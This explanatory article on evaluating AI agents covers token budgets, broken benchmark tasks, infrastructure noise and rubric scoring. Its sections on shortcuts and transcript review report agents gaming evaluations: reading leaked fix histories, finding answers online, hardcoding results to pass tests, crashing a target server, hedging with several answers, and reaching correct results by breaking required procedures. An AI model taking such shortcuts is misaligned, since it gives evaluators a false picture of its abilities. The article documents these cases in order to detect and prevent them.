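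A buyer should normally set the budget in money or time. In *Harness-Bench*, which ran both models in OpenClaw, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 73.1 at about 32 cents a task and GPT-5.6 Luna scored 67.8 at about one cent. Whether five points are worth thirty times the price depends on how much a failure would cost the buyer. Harness developers should report resource use as well as success rates. Vats and Golev found in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* that the choice of harness changed the tokens used per solved task by up to 40 times, while success rates for the same model differed by at most 8 points. With differences like these, a tight token limit could easily determine which harness scores higher.

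Giving every model the same number of tokens is a convenient way for researchers to compare them, but a low limit can distort the trend in capability over time. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tracks cyber abilities with a simple harness and 2.5 million tokens per task. AISI acknowledges that this lowers the results, but without the limit agents succeed so often that it cannot calculate time horizons. AISI's *More compute, more capability* compared that limit with one of 50 million tokens. The larger budget raised the estimated 80%-success time horizon at the frontier from about 2 hours to 14. Newer models gained more, so the trend over the past year was about 60% steeper. A plot of success against token budget would show this effect, which is hidden in a single score.

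A safety evaluator should keep raising the budget until success levels off or the cost exceeds what an attacker could afford. On one simulated cyberattack that would take an expert about 20 hours, no model AISI tested succeeded with less than 30 million tokens. Extra tokens don't help on every task, and on HealthBench every model's score levelled off within its usual budget. But *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) warns that an apparent plateau can also come from a limit on turns or time. Before concluding that more tokens would not help, the evaluator should check whether one of those limits stopped the agent.

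## Building the tasks and fixing the run conditions

A limit on turns can make a capable agent look incapable, and so can many faults unrelated to the model or its harness. The task may require something its instructions omit, the machine may run out of memory, or the company hosting the model may cut its answers short. Other faults let an agent pass without doing the work. Evaluators who don't check for both kinds of fault will mistake some of them for differences between agents.

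### Writing a task that an agent can fairly pass or fail

The instructions have to state everything the grader checks, or give the agent a way to find it out. If the grader in the refund example expects \$54.04, the returns policy has to specify whether the shop refunds delivery charges. Otherwise, a sensible agent could refund a different amount and fail. Anthropic suggests asking whether two experts would independently reach the same verdict on an attempt. Some tasks in Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, asked for a script without specifying where to save it, but the tests checked one particular location. Several METR tasks told agents to reach a certain score, but the grader required them to exceed it. Claude models lost marks for following the instructions, while models that ignored the stated target did better.

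In *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026) require every check to trace back to a requirement, and every requirement to have a check. They also reject tasks that are hard only because of unstated details such as the number of decimal places or the column order.

The task's author then writes a reference solution, which is known to be correct, and runs the grader on it. If it passes, the task is solvable and the grader accepts at least one right answer. The author should also grade a few wrong answers, such as a refund of the wrong amount or no refund at all. The ComtradeBench grader that gave invented records a score of 0.987 would have failed this check. But the grader should also accept correct solutions that differ from the reference. On a τ²-bench flight-booking task, Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy that got the customer a better result,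 and the grader marked its solution as a failure.

Every trial should start from a fresh copy of the environment. If a refund issued in an earlier trial is still in the database, the next agent may find the work already done. In some of Anthropic's internal tests, Claude gained an advantage by reading the history of code changes left over from previous trials. When trials share machines, one memory shortage can make many of them fail together, so ten such failures should count as one piece of evidence.

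The task set should also include cases where the agent should make no changes. If every customer qualifies for a refund, an agent that refunds everyone gets full marks. Adding customers who have missed the deadline fixes this, but an agent that crashes immediately will also leave their records correct. The grader must therefore also check that the agent told these customers why it refused the refund.

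### How many hard tasks are broken

Harbor is software for running agents in isolated environments. Shi and colleagues converted benchmarks to Harbor's format, then searched 6,627 tasks from 54 benchmarks for ones that were hard for good reasons. They also used the format to compare models and harnesses.

| Stage | Tasks left |
| --- | --- |
| Full pool | 6,627 |
| Kept tasks that three leading models passed in at most 6 of 18 trials | 1,311 |
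| Gemini 3 Flash read the tests and transcripts and rejected poor tasks | 307 |
| Fourteen human reviewers checked the rest | More than 110 |
| Three senior reviewers chose for difficulty, variety and insight | 100 |
| Reviewers repaired faulty tasks and dropped those that stayed broken or became too easy | 82 |

The human audit found that about a third of the hardest candidates were broken. Four tasks from GAIA2 had a grader that waited for simulated events, but the software connecting GAIA2 to Harbor never triggered them, so every trial timed out whatever the agent did. The tests for a task from SWE-bench Pro required particular labels in a web page's code and particular wording in log messages. Neither requirement was in the instructions, so a correct solution could fail.

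A third is probably too high an estimate for benchmarks in general, because the search began with tasks that agents usually fail, and those are more likely to be broken. The search would also miss many tasks whose tests are too lenient, because agents usually pass them. A team checking its own tasks should start with those that no agent passes, which Anthropic says are usually broken when the agents run frontier models. It should then check a sample of those that every agent passes.

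### Why OpenAI dropped two coding benchmarks

Each task in SWE-bench Verified gives an agent a bug report from an open-source Python project, and hidden tests grade the fix. Before releasing the benchmark in August 2024, OpenAI had three engineers check each of 1,699 candidate tasks and kept 500. But in February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that many tests rejected correct solutions and that models had seen some of the answers in training.

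At least six engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5% of the 138 tasks, the tests required details of one specific implementation. For example, one task is to show type information in diagrams, but its tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never names. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features the description didn't mention. For example, one task's description covers a single bug, but its tests came from a fix for three.

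These faults affected about 82 tasks, or 16% of the whole benchmark. A model with no inside knowledge would therefore have struggled to score much above 84%, and the best score at the time was 80.9%. Most of the remaining room for improvement was in tasks that a good programmer could fail.

Knowledge that isn't in the task description helps on these tasks. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the description didn't explicitly ask for, and the model's reasoning shows that it recalled the parameter from a later version of the software. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models about every task, for 15 turns each. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce details of some fixes or task descriptions. They had therefore seen some of the material, but this doesn't show how much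 it raised their scores.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, and five months later it audited that benchmark too. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI investigators judged 200 of them broken (27.4% of the benchmark), with a researcher making the final decision, while human engineers put the number at 249 (34.1%). OpenAI's overall estimate is that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

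The best score on those 731 tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Even if the top-scoring agent passed every sound task, it must have earned between 8 and 14 points of its score on broken ones, depending on which count of broken tasks is right. Some tests were so lenient that they passed incomplete fixes, and the engineers judged this to be the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark. Memorized or copied solutions could account for other passes.

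OpenAI has withdrawn its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro without naming a replacement. It wants experienced developers to write new benchmarks specifically for testing models, because tests from a project's history often check for one particular change rather than accept any valid solution. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) moves toward this by using grading criteria that open-source maintainers wrote. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5% on it, so there is still room for improvement. Cognition sells a coding agent, so it has an interest in how people measure such agents.

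Ganhotra (2026) complains in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that OpenAI published its findings on both benchmarks without saying which tasks were broken. With a list of the broken tasks, anyone could have recalculated old scores on the sound tasks alone.

### Closing off shortcuts

Evaluators can do little about what was in a model's training data, except write new tasks and keep them private. But they can often prevent solution contamination, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation's (CAISI) term for an agent finding answers during a trial. This can happen even with a benchmark released after the model.

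The test environment sometimes contains the answer. SWE-bench Pro's containers (the isolated systems in which agents work) held each project's full change history, including the correct fix, according to a Datacurve analysis reported in ProPakistani's *Claude AI Models Found Using Benchmark Loophole to Get Higher Scores* (2026). Most models didn't use it, but Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 did in more than 12% of the trials reviewed. The tester Artificial Analysis had dropped the benchmark for this reason before OpenAI's audit, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

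CAIS hides the history from the agent, restores it only for grading, and blocks GitHub, where the projects are public. It warns that the official Harbor copies of the tasks may still leak the answers. Two scores on "SWE-bench Pro" may therefore differ in whether the agent could see the answers.

Internet access creates the same problem on a larger scale. On Cybench, a set of hacking challenges in which agents look for a secret string, CAISI caught GPT-5 three times and o3 once finding solutions online. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, describes an earlier experiment in which blocking a site that hosted many benchmarks lowered performance by about 15%. Cutting off the internet completely would also prevent legitimate work, such as installing software. As a compromise, CAISI runs coding tests offline but lets agents in cyber tests install packages and visit approved sites, according to its *Practices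 for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*.

Agents can also satisfy the grader in a way the task's author never intended. In one CAISI task, the agent was supposed to attack a server through a specific known vulnerability, but the grader checked only whether the server had stopped responding. GPT-4o kept sending the server random data until it stopped responding. CAISI now tells agents that such an attempt will fail, and that they may download the target's source code, as a human researcher would. If evaluators state a rule but don't enforce it, the models that ignore it get higher scores.

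### Memory and processing power

A sound task can still give different results on different machines. Anthropic noticed this when its scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0 didn't match the official leaderboard. The benchmark recommends an amount of memory and processing power for each task. Anthropic's system reserved exactly that much and killed any container that went over it, even for a moment, while the leaderboard's system let containers go over it briefly.

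Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* tested one Claude model in one harness on the same tasks under six resource settings, from strict enforcement of the recommended amounts to no limit. Infrastructure failures fell at each looser setting, and results from three of the settings show how success changed.

| Resource limit | Trials lost to infrastructure failures | Success rate compared with strict enforcement |
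| --- | --- | --- |
| Recommended amount, strictly enforced | 5.8% | Baseline |
| Three times the recommended amount | 2.1% | About 2 points higher, within noise (p = 0.40) |
| No limit | 0.5% | 6 points higher (p < 0.01) |

Raising resources to as much as three times the recommended amount mostly prevented crashes, which did little for the score because most of the agents that crashed would have failed anyway. Removing the limit entirely reduced crashes by only another 1.6 points but raised success by almost 4, so the extra resources were also helping agents solve tasks. On one statistics task, some models began by installing a large set of data-science packages. Under a tight limit they ran out of memory before writing any code, while models that wrote the mathematics from scratch could continue. Both approaches are valid, but which one succeeds depends on the memory limit.

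The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where five times the memory raised scores by 1.54 points. Anthropic advises being sceptical of leads of less than 3 points on agentic leaderboards unless the configurations are documented and match.

It also recommends setting a guaranteed amount of memory and a higher limit at which the system kills the container, with the two close enough that scores at both settings differ only by noise. Applying this rule takes many trials, because in a small test almost any difference falls within the noise. The right gap will also vary by benchmark. Cognition already lists results for Terminal-Bench 4.0, so the threefold figure from version 2.0 may be out of date.

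Either the agent or the infrastructure can cause a memory crash. If the instructions state the memory limit and the agent exceeds it, the crash fairly counts as a failure. If another trial was using the memory, the evaluator should rerun the crashed trial.

### Model providers and interfaces

Most evaluators access a model through an application programming interface (API) run by its developer or another company. Epoch AI tested several open models through different providers on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 science questions, and every model's results varied by provider. Some providers rejected requests that came too fast. Others returned empty or truncated answers, or enforced a lower output limit than they advertised. One provider never received the reasoning effort setting, so gpt-oss-120B performed the same at low, medium and high effort. Recently released models, which people most want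 to test, had the most trouble.

Epoch counted a request as a wrong answer if it still failed after three retries, which makes unreliable providers look worse. It normally makes sure no errors remain in its published benchmark results. Either policy can be reasonable, but the same model would score differently under each.

The request format matters too. Most providers accept OpenAI's older Chat Completions format, so it is convenient for testing every model the same way. But MiniMax reported a 23-percentage-point difference on τ-bench between its own API implementation and that format, and OpenAI reported gains of up to 3% on SWE-bench Verified from its newer Responses API. Although each company was reporting on its own interface, these results suggest that a common format can handicap some models, much as a common harness can.

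Some changes are outside the evaluator's control. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) found in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* that some providers replaced a model's weights without changing its name or telling users. A service that routes requests to several providers could also supply versions of a model with different numerical precision. To detect such changes during a long comparison, an evaluator can run the same few tasks with an unchanged agent at the beginning and end. If the scores differ by more than chance would explain, something outside the agent has probably changed.

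### Reading transcripts

The main way to check for these faults is to read what the agents did, because the score doesn't show them. Anthropic does not take a score at face value until someone has read some of the transcripts. Transcripts of failed runs show whether the agent made a mistake or the grader rejected good work, as it did with Claude Opus 4.5 on CORE-Bench. Successful runs need reading too, because that is where shortcuts appear.

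Kapoor and colleagues ran 21,730 trials, too many to read by hand. They used a language model to search 1,634 transcripts from three benchmarks for specific behaviours, then checked a sample of what it flagged. On AssistantBench, which tests web research, agents found the official answers in eight cases, either in the dataset on Hugging Face or in a paper. On two scientific benchmarks, some agents wrote plausible results directly into their code to pass the tests. In about 40% of failed tasks, agents had run into an obstacle such as a crashing browser or a missing file, though some might have failed anyway.

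The transcripts also revealed conflicting instructions. AssistantBench's instructions required an empty answer if the agent couldn't find the information, while the harness's instructions required an answer marked as unsuccessful. Some models explained why they were abstaining, and the grader counted the explanation as a wrong answer.

The most damaging discovery was that τ-bench's official few-shot harness included real test tasks among its worked examples. Kapoor and colleagues found this only after paying for their runs on the airline tasks, and threw out the results. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues used the benchmark's few-shot harness on retail tasks, so anyone relying on those results should check the retail examples for the same leak.

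CAISI's reviewing models did better when it gave them the intended solution, whether the agent had passed, and examples of what did and did not count as cheating. CAISI began with reviewers that flagged too much, had people check the flags, and refined the rules where reviewers disagreed. Automated reviewers can still miss shortcuts, so the number they find is best treated as a minimum.

Models try shortcuts often enough to justify the effort. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that in AISI's cyber tests, GPT-5.4 tried them most often, at 14.1%, and Claude Mythos Preview least often, at 7.8%. Many attempts fail, so these rates don't show how much shortcuts inflated the scores.

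### What to freeze and record

Publishing transcripts lets other people make the same checks. After users discovered that SWE-bench Verified leaked future code, they could check the public logs to see which leaderboard results the leak had affected. CAISI had been allowing internet access when it ran the benchmark, and learned from other evaluators' transcripts that they did not. The benchmark's documentation had not made the preferred setting clear.

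Ganhotra argues that every leaderboard should come with an audit trail covering how people reviewed the tasks, what they removed, what hidden details the tests require, and how they limited leaks. If part of a benchmark is cleaner than the rest, he wants a separate score for that part. An evaluator comparing agents should keep the following settings fixed, except the one under test, and publish them all with the score.

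| Setting | What to record |
| --- | --- |
| Tasks | Benchmark version, tasks removed or repaired, and the number actually run |
| Environment | Container image, software versions, files and histories removed, and how it resets between trials |
| Machine | Guaranteed memory and processors, the limit at which the system kills a trial, and how many trials run at once |
| Internet | Sites allowed or blocked, the rules given to the agent, and how the evaluator enforces them |
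| Model | Exact version, provider, API, numerical precision if known, and dates of the runs |
| Model settings | Reasoning effort, temperature and maximum output length |
| Harness | Version, prompts, tools, and any worked examples |
| Budget | Limits on tokens, money, turns and time for each trial |
| Supporting models | Versions and prompts of any simulated user or model judge |
| Grader | Version, tests, and results on the reference solution and on deliberately wrong answers |
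| Errors | What counts as an infrastructure failure, how many occurred, and when the evaluator reruns a trial |
| Transcripts | Where they are, how many people or models read, and what they found |

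## Scoring agent work with a rubric

In the refund example, a program can grade most of the work by comparing the final database with the correct one. Suppose the shop's manager instead asks an agent to find out why refunds rose last quarter and write a report. There is no correct report to compare it with, and two good reports might have almost no sentences in common. Evaluators usually grade this kind of work with a rubric. The criteria they write and the way they combine the results can determine which agent scores higher.

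### When a program can grade

A program is the better grader whenever someone can state the condition for success exactly. It is cheap and consistent, and it can run tests on a coding agent's fix or look up whether an order exists. Anthropic recommends programs where possible, model judges where the task needs more flexibility, and people mainly to check the automated graders. A program can still be too strict. On CORE-Bench, where agents reproduce the results of scientific papers, one grader rejected 96.12 because the expected answer was 96.124991.

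Programs can also give partial credit. In *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents* (2026), agents work with spreadsheets, calendars, browsers and other office tools, and a Python program checks the final files against a list of conditions. If an agent meets eight out of ten, the program can record either a failure or a score of 80%.

A person or a model has to grade when a criterion requires judgment, such as whether a report explains the cause of a problem, whether a design suits the client, or whether the agent treated an upset customer considerately. Many tasks need both programs and judges. *Claw-Eval* (2026) uses programs to check safety rules and a model judge to grade open-ended qualities. Working alone, a model judge missed 12 of 27 safety violations, even though it had the full transcript and the programs' source code. When it was also given the audit logs, it missed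 the same 12 and raised two false alarms. Evaluators should therefore use programs for every criterion that a program can check, and a judge only for the rest.

### Writing the criteria

Rubric writers usually ask experts what they would check if a colleague handed them the work. *Open-Sourcing Harvey’s Long Horizon Legal Agent Benchmark* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026) describes one such rubric. Harvey makes AI software for lawyers, and its benchmark is called LAB. In one task, the agent reads the documents for a fictional \$458 million company purchase, looks for contract terms that take effect when the company changes owner, and writes a memo on the risks. The documents contain nine planted legal issues, and the rubric has 57 criteria. Each issue has between four and nine criteria, covering points such as the facts, the issue's seriousness, the money at stake, and what the client should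 do. To meet one criterion, the memo must state that a particular licence stops being exclusive after the sale.

Each criterion, like the task itself, should be specific enough that two experts would agree on the verdict. For example, "the report gives total refunds of \$48,200" is specific enough, but "the report is thorough" is not. Each criterion should also make only one claim. If it requires both the right cause and the right total, neither a pass nor a fail accurately describes a report that gets only one of them right. PaperBench, a test of research skills, splits requirements until an expert who knows the relevant paper could check each one in less than 15 minutes. Anthropic suggests judging each dimension of the work separately and letting a model judge answer "Unknown" when it lacks the information.

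A criterion can be specific and still reward the wrong behaviour. APEX-Agents, a test of professional work, had criteria that checked only whether the correct information appeared in the answer. *Introducing APEX-Agents 1.1* (Bennett, Vidgen and colleagues, 2026) reports that models learned to raise their scores by giving several answers where the task called for one, a practice it calls "scattergunning". The new version gives no credit on a criterion if the agent hedges, and it warns agents in advance. Some older models still lost more than 20% under the new rule. The researchers also had to revise the tasks so that each had one correct answer, because listing alternatives is reasonable when the instructions are ambiguous.

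A rubric, like any other grader, needs testing against a reference solution. For the original APEX-Agents, experts wrote a reference solution for each task and graded it against the rubric's criteria. Other experts then did 96 tasks from scratch. About 10% of those tasks had a minor problem in the instructions, the rubric or the accompanying data, and the team looked for the same problems in the remaining tasks.

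The grader must also be able to see what the criterion is about. Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026), an independent run of LAB, found that its judges couldn't see tracked changes in Word documents. Some tasks require edits to a contract, and without the tracked changes a judge can't tell which text the agent inserted or deleted. Vals AI fixed the problem without changing the rubric.

### Turning judgments into a score

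For the report on refunds, suppose the rubric gives 5 points for identifying the cause, 3 for the correct total and 2 for a workable remedy. It subtracts 4 points for a serious error, which here is printing customers' full card numbers. A common way to combine the judgments is

$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum_i w_i m_i - \sum_j v_j e_j}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Here $m_i$ is 1 if the work meets criterion $i$ and 0 otherwise, and $w_i$ is the number of points for meeting it. Likewise, $e_j$ is 1 if the work contains error $j$, and $v_j$ is the penalty for it. The denominator is the maximum score, in this case 10.

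Agent A identifies the cause and gets the total right, but makes the serious error of printing the card numbers. It scores $(5+3-4)/10 = 0.4$. Agent B gets only the total right and scores $3/10 = 0.3$. If the evaluator treats the serious error as an automatic failure, Agent A fails and Agent B ranks higher. If the evaluator gives credit only for work that meets every criterion and contains no serious error, neither agent gets credit.

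| Scoring rule | Agent A | Agent B | Which is better |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weighted sum with a penalty | 0.4 | 0.3 | A |
| Automatic failure for the serious error | 0 | 0.3 | B |
| All-or-nothing | 0 | 0 | Tie |

The size of the penalty is also a value judgment. With a penalty of $v$, agent A scores $(8-v)/10$, so the agents tie when $v$ is 5. The evaluator chose 4, which treats leaking card numbers as slightly less bad than failing to find the cause, and few shops would agree with that. Automatic failure is more suitable for an error that good work can't make up for.

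But automatic failure means one mistaken judgment can reduce the whole score to zero. If the grader mistakes a masked card number for a full one, agent A gets zero for a good report. Evaluators should therefore reserve automatic failure for errors that the grader can identify reliably. For example, a program could search the report for full card numbers.

In a long rubric, a weighted sum can make a fatal flaw look minor. *BankerToolBench* (Lau, Dücker and colleagues, 2026) averages 150 criteria per task, each weighted 1, 3, 5 or 10. If the average weight were 4, failing one critical criterion would lower the score by 10 points out of 600, or about 1.7%. Lau and colleagues acknowledge that a piece of work can score above 95% and still be unfit to send to a client.

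### Early rubrics for medicine and research

OpenAI's HealthBench uses rubrics to score a model's single reply to each of 5,000 health conversations. OpenAI developed it with 262 physicians, and it has 48,562 criteria, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*. National Law Review's *HealthBench* explains that the criteria cover accuracy, completeness, awareness of context, communication and instruction following. Scoring these separately can show whether a model made a medical error or explained itself badly. A newer version, HealthBench Professional, has 525 tasks written by physicians. GPT-6 Astra had the best score in November 2026, at 64.5%, according to the *APEX Benchmarks* page from Mercor, a company that recruits experts to build AI tests and training data.

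*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to work that takes people days. An agent must replicate a machine-learning paper's results by writing all the code itself, without seeing the rubric. The benchmark has 8,316 pass-or-fail requirements across 20 papers, or about 416 per paper.

Each paper's requirements form a tree. At the top is the replication as a whole, which branches into the paper's main contributions, then into more detailed parts, and finally into the requirements that the judge marks. Every item has a weight relative to the others in its group, and each parent's score is the weighted average of its children's scores. A requirement's share of the final score is therefore

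$$\text{share} = \prod_{k} \frac{w_k}{W_k}$$

where the product runs over each level from the requirement up to the top, $w_k$ is the item's weight at that level, and $W_k$ is the total weight of its group.

Suppose a paper has a main experiment with weight 3 and a smaller one with weight 1, so the main experiment accounts for 75% of the score. The main experiment has three requirements: the code must be correct (weight 1), it must run (weight 1), and the results must match the paper's (weight 2). If an agent's code is correct and runs but gives different results, the agent earns half of the 75%, or 37.5% of the total score.

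The weights in the tree fix each branch's share of the score, however many criteria the branch contains. In a flat, unweighted list, an issue with nine criteria counts more than twice as much as one with four, even if both matter equally to the client.

PaperBench's three kinds of requirement correspond to the three in the example. Most partial attempts would score zero if only matching results counted, and grading only the code would require the judge to decide whether it worked without running it. PaperBench therefore copies the finished code to a new machine and runs it there, which also helps the judge distinguish real results from numbers the agent typed in. With the same harness, OpenAI's o1 scored 43.4% on a cheaper version of the benchmark that grades only the code, but 24.4% on the full version.

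Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the best score in PaperBench's main comparison in early 2025, at 21.0%, but much stronger models have since replaced it. On three of the papers, people with doctoral training in machine learning reached 41.4% after 48 hours of work, counting the best of three attempts at each paper. A score well below 100% can therefore represent a good deal of skilled work.

### Rubrics for banking and law

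BankerToolBench has 100 tasks of the kind banks give junior staff, such as building a financial model or a slide deck for a client. The bankers who did them took five hours on average. The judge is an agent that can open the spreadsheets and run code. This matters because Claude Opus 4.6 produced financial models that looked good, but most of the important values were typed in instead of calculated with formulas, so a banker couldn't change an assumption and see the effect.

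The best model tested, GPT-5.4, failed nearly half the criteria. To learn how often the work was usable, Lau and colleagues asked bankers to rate finished work from 1 (unusable) to 5 (ready to send) without using the rubric. They then found the rubric score that best separated work rated 4 or 5 from the rest, and GPT-5.4 exceeded it on 16% of tasks. It met every critical criterion on only 2%, and the bankers rated none of the models' work as ready to send. These results are from April 2026 and don't include the newest models.

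*APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026) takes nearly the opposite approach. Its 480 tasks in banking, consulting and law average only 4.06 criteria each, and an agent has to meet all of them. Many tasks require a single figure, such as a company's ratio of share price to earnings, which the agent can get right only if many earlier steps are right. Such a rubric is quick to apply but reveals little about where the work went wrong. The bankers who worked with Lau and colleagues considered the *APEX-Agents* rubrics incomplete.

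When the benchmark came out in January 2026, the best agent completed 24.0% of the tasks. By November, Gemini 4 Carbon led with 84.2%. Part of this increase came from version 1.1, which raised scores overall by cutting the set to 240 tasks and clarifying them.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Average criteria per task | Main score | Best result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PaperBench | 20 | 416 | Weighted tree | 21.0% (2025) |
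| BankerToolBench | 100 | 150 | Weighted sum | Just over half (April 2026) |
| APEX-Agents | 240, originally 480 | About 4 in the original | All-or-nothing | 84.2% (November 2026) |
| Harvey LAB | 120 in the private test set | About 60 in the public set | All-or-nothing | 27.1% (November 2026) |

LAB began with 1,250 public tasks and more than 75,000 criteria. It has since grown to 1,749 tasks and over 100,000 criteria, according to Mercor's *Harvey LAB* page. The scores in the table are not comparable because the tasks and scoring rules differ so much.

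### Partial credit or a finished job

Grupen and colleagues argue for all-or-nothing scoring because a memo that finds eight of ten legal risks isn't 80% useful. One of the missing risks could change the price of the deal, and someone would have to redo the analysis to find it. Anthropic prefers partial credit for tasks with several components. A support agent that identifies the problem and verifies the customer, but can't issue the refund, is better than one that fails immediately.

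On LAB, the two approaches produce very different scores for the same work. In the November results from Vals AI, Gemini 4 Argon met 96.3% of the criteria but completed only 27.1% of the tasks. If each task had 60 criteria and failures were independent, an agent that met 96.3% of the criteria would complete about $0.963^{60}$, or 10%, of the tasks. The actual figure is higher, probably because failures cluster in the harder tasks.

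All-or-nothing scoring magnifies small differences between strong agents, much as long tasks magnify small differences in accuracy per step. GPT-6.2 Astra met 94.6% of the criteria, 1.7 percentage points below Gemini 4 Argon, but completed 16.3% of the tasks, almost 11 points below Gemini. The two measures can also rank agents differently. Muse Ember met slightly fewer criteria than Wonder Full but completed more of the tasks, 25.0% compared with 23.3%. That difference is only two tasks out of 120, so it could easily be chance.

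All-or-nothing scoring can give weak agents a score of zero even when they meet some of the criteria. In July, Artificial Analysis' *Announcing Harvey LAB-AA* (2026) reported results from its own version of LAB, in which 13 of the 28 models completed no tasks. A developer trying to improve one of those models would learn nothing from the main score, but the share of criteria met could still show progress.

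A faulty criterion also distorts scores much more under all-or-nothing scoring. Harvey removed 17 criteria that no agent could have met from its private set of 120 tasks. If each was in a different task, about 14% of the tasks had been impossible to complete. They would have changed the average share of criteria met by only a fraction of a percentage point. Before evaluators use all-or-nothing scoring with long rubrics, they need to check every criterion for faults and make sure it is essential.

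Which score is better depends on who will use it. A law firm deciding whether to send out an agent's work without review needs the completion rate. If a lawyer will check and finish every memo, partial credit is more relevant, though measuring the time the lawyer saves would be better still. Once the judge has marked the criteria, reporting both scores takes almost no extra work. *Odysseys* (2026), a benchmark of long web-browsing tasks, reports both the average share of criteria met and the share of tasks with a perfect score.

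### Comparing whole pieces of work

Evaluators can also skip the rubric and ask experts which of two pieces of work is better. OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, based on real work such as legal documents, slide decks and engineering designs. For the 220 public tasks, experts in each occupation ranked a model's work and a professional's without knowing which was which. The main score is how often the model's work won or tied.

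This method can capture qualities that nobody thought to put in a rubric, such as whether a presentation looks professional. It also avoids a ceiling on scores, because evaluators can replace the human work with stronger model work once models win nearly every time.

Expert grading takes a lot of time, however. Each model produced three pieces of work per task, and three experts graded each piece, for a total of 1,980 comparisons per model. An expert's first comparison on a task took 109 minutes on average. At that rate, grading one model would take about 3,600 hours, although later comparisons on the same task may have been faster. The blinding was also imperfect, because Grok's work sometimes included its name and experts may have recognized other models by their style.

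A loss doesn't show how bad the work was, so Patwardhan and colleagues asked other experts to review tasks that GPT-5 had lost. The experts judged the work bad or catastrophic in about 29% of their ratings, including roughly 3% catastrophic. In 23%, they disagreed with the original verdict and preferred GPT-5's work. In most of the rest, they found it acceptable but not as good as the professional's. A rubric with penalties could have distinguished dangerous errors from minor flaws, such as a dull slide, without a second round of grading.

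The best model in 2025 was Claude Opus 4.1, which won or tied 47.6% of the time. Mercor now lists Claude Opus 5.5 at 88.3% on the public tasks, but it doesn't say how it graded them, so the two figures may not be comparable.

A judge can also use a rubric when comparing two pieces of work. In *Joules-to-GDP* (2026), a model judge is given a rubric for each GDPval task and then compares the agent's work with the expert's, without labels showing which is which. This costs much less than hiring experts to judge the work, and the rubric focuses the judge on what matters in the task.

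### Grading the result or the path

Anthropic usually recommends grading what an agent produced instead of the steps it took, because a grader that requires certain tool calls in a certain order would fail other valid approaches. But some steps are part of the job, such as asking for confirmation before a return, which τ-bench requires.

*Beyond Task Completion* (2026) examined how often agents reach the right result by breaking rules like this. It counts a customer-service trial as a success only if the final state is correct and the agent also passes six checks on its conduct. This is automatic failure applied to the path:

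$$U' = U \times I_1 \times I_2 \times \dots \times I_6$$

$U$ is 1 if the final state is correct, and each $I$ is 1 if the agent passed that check. About 27% of GPT-5's apparent successes failed at least one check. For a Mistral model, the share was 76% in retail tasks and 78% in airline tasks. Two of the checks test whether the agent followed the user's intentions and answered their questions, so some of these failures were poor service rather than broken procedures.

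The number of violations depends heavily on what counts as one. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) found at least one violation in 48 of 58 trials where Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a perfect score for its result. But the agent often broke a rule against messaging the customer and calling a tool at the same time. Breaking that rule matters much less than skipping a confirmation, so a rubric for conduct should give it much less weight.

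A grader can check the path an agent took without penalizing unusual methods. *NFTBench* (2026) tests agents that handle NFTs, digital tokens that people can own and trade. It compares three graders on trial records with known violations inserted. One that checked only the final state caught 6 of 285 unintended transfers. A second also compared the final state with the starting one, but it missed 239 of 254 cases in which the agent gave another account permission to move a token and later withdrew it. The other account could have taken the token in between. A grader that read the full record caught all 1,357 violations in the test and accepted all 366 legal alternative methods, because it checked for forbidden actions and didn't require a particular sequence.

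In the benchmark's ordinary results, replacing the full grader with the second one raised scores by at most 0.017 and did not change the ranking. Result grading may therefore be good enough for comparing models on these tasks, but it would be a poor basis for deciding whether to trust one of them with someone's tokens.

Some evaluations combine scores for the agent's answer and the path it took. *GroundEval* (2026) gives the path 50% to 70% of the score, depending on the type of task, and then reduces the total if the agent broke access rules. An agent with a violation rate of 50% keeps a quarter of its score. Evaluations should report the separate scores alongside the combined one, because a combined score of 0.5 could come from a good answer reached improperly or from a careful search that found the wrong answer.

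### Who should write the criteria

Writing a new rubric for every task takes a lot of expert time. PaperBench's rubrics took several weeks per paper, with help from one of that paper's authors. PaperBench also reports that it was hard to train other people to write them well. A shared rubric only has to be written once, and it makes scores easier to compare across tasks. But criteria that apply to every task tend to cover general qualities, which models may already be very good at.

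In *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (Park and Han, 2026), three readers used the same 16 criteria to grade 6 Korean student essays and 24 essays by language models. The models' essays scored 18.35 points higher out of 100. Spelling and an appropriate formal style accounted for 44.7% of that gap, and the models' essays received the maximum spelling score in every rating. Students did as well or better on creativity, though the readers agreed less about it. The sample is small and the models were not agents, but spelling and style could easily account for much of the score difference under a shared rubric for business reports too.

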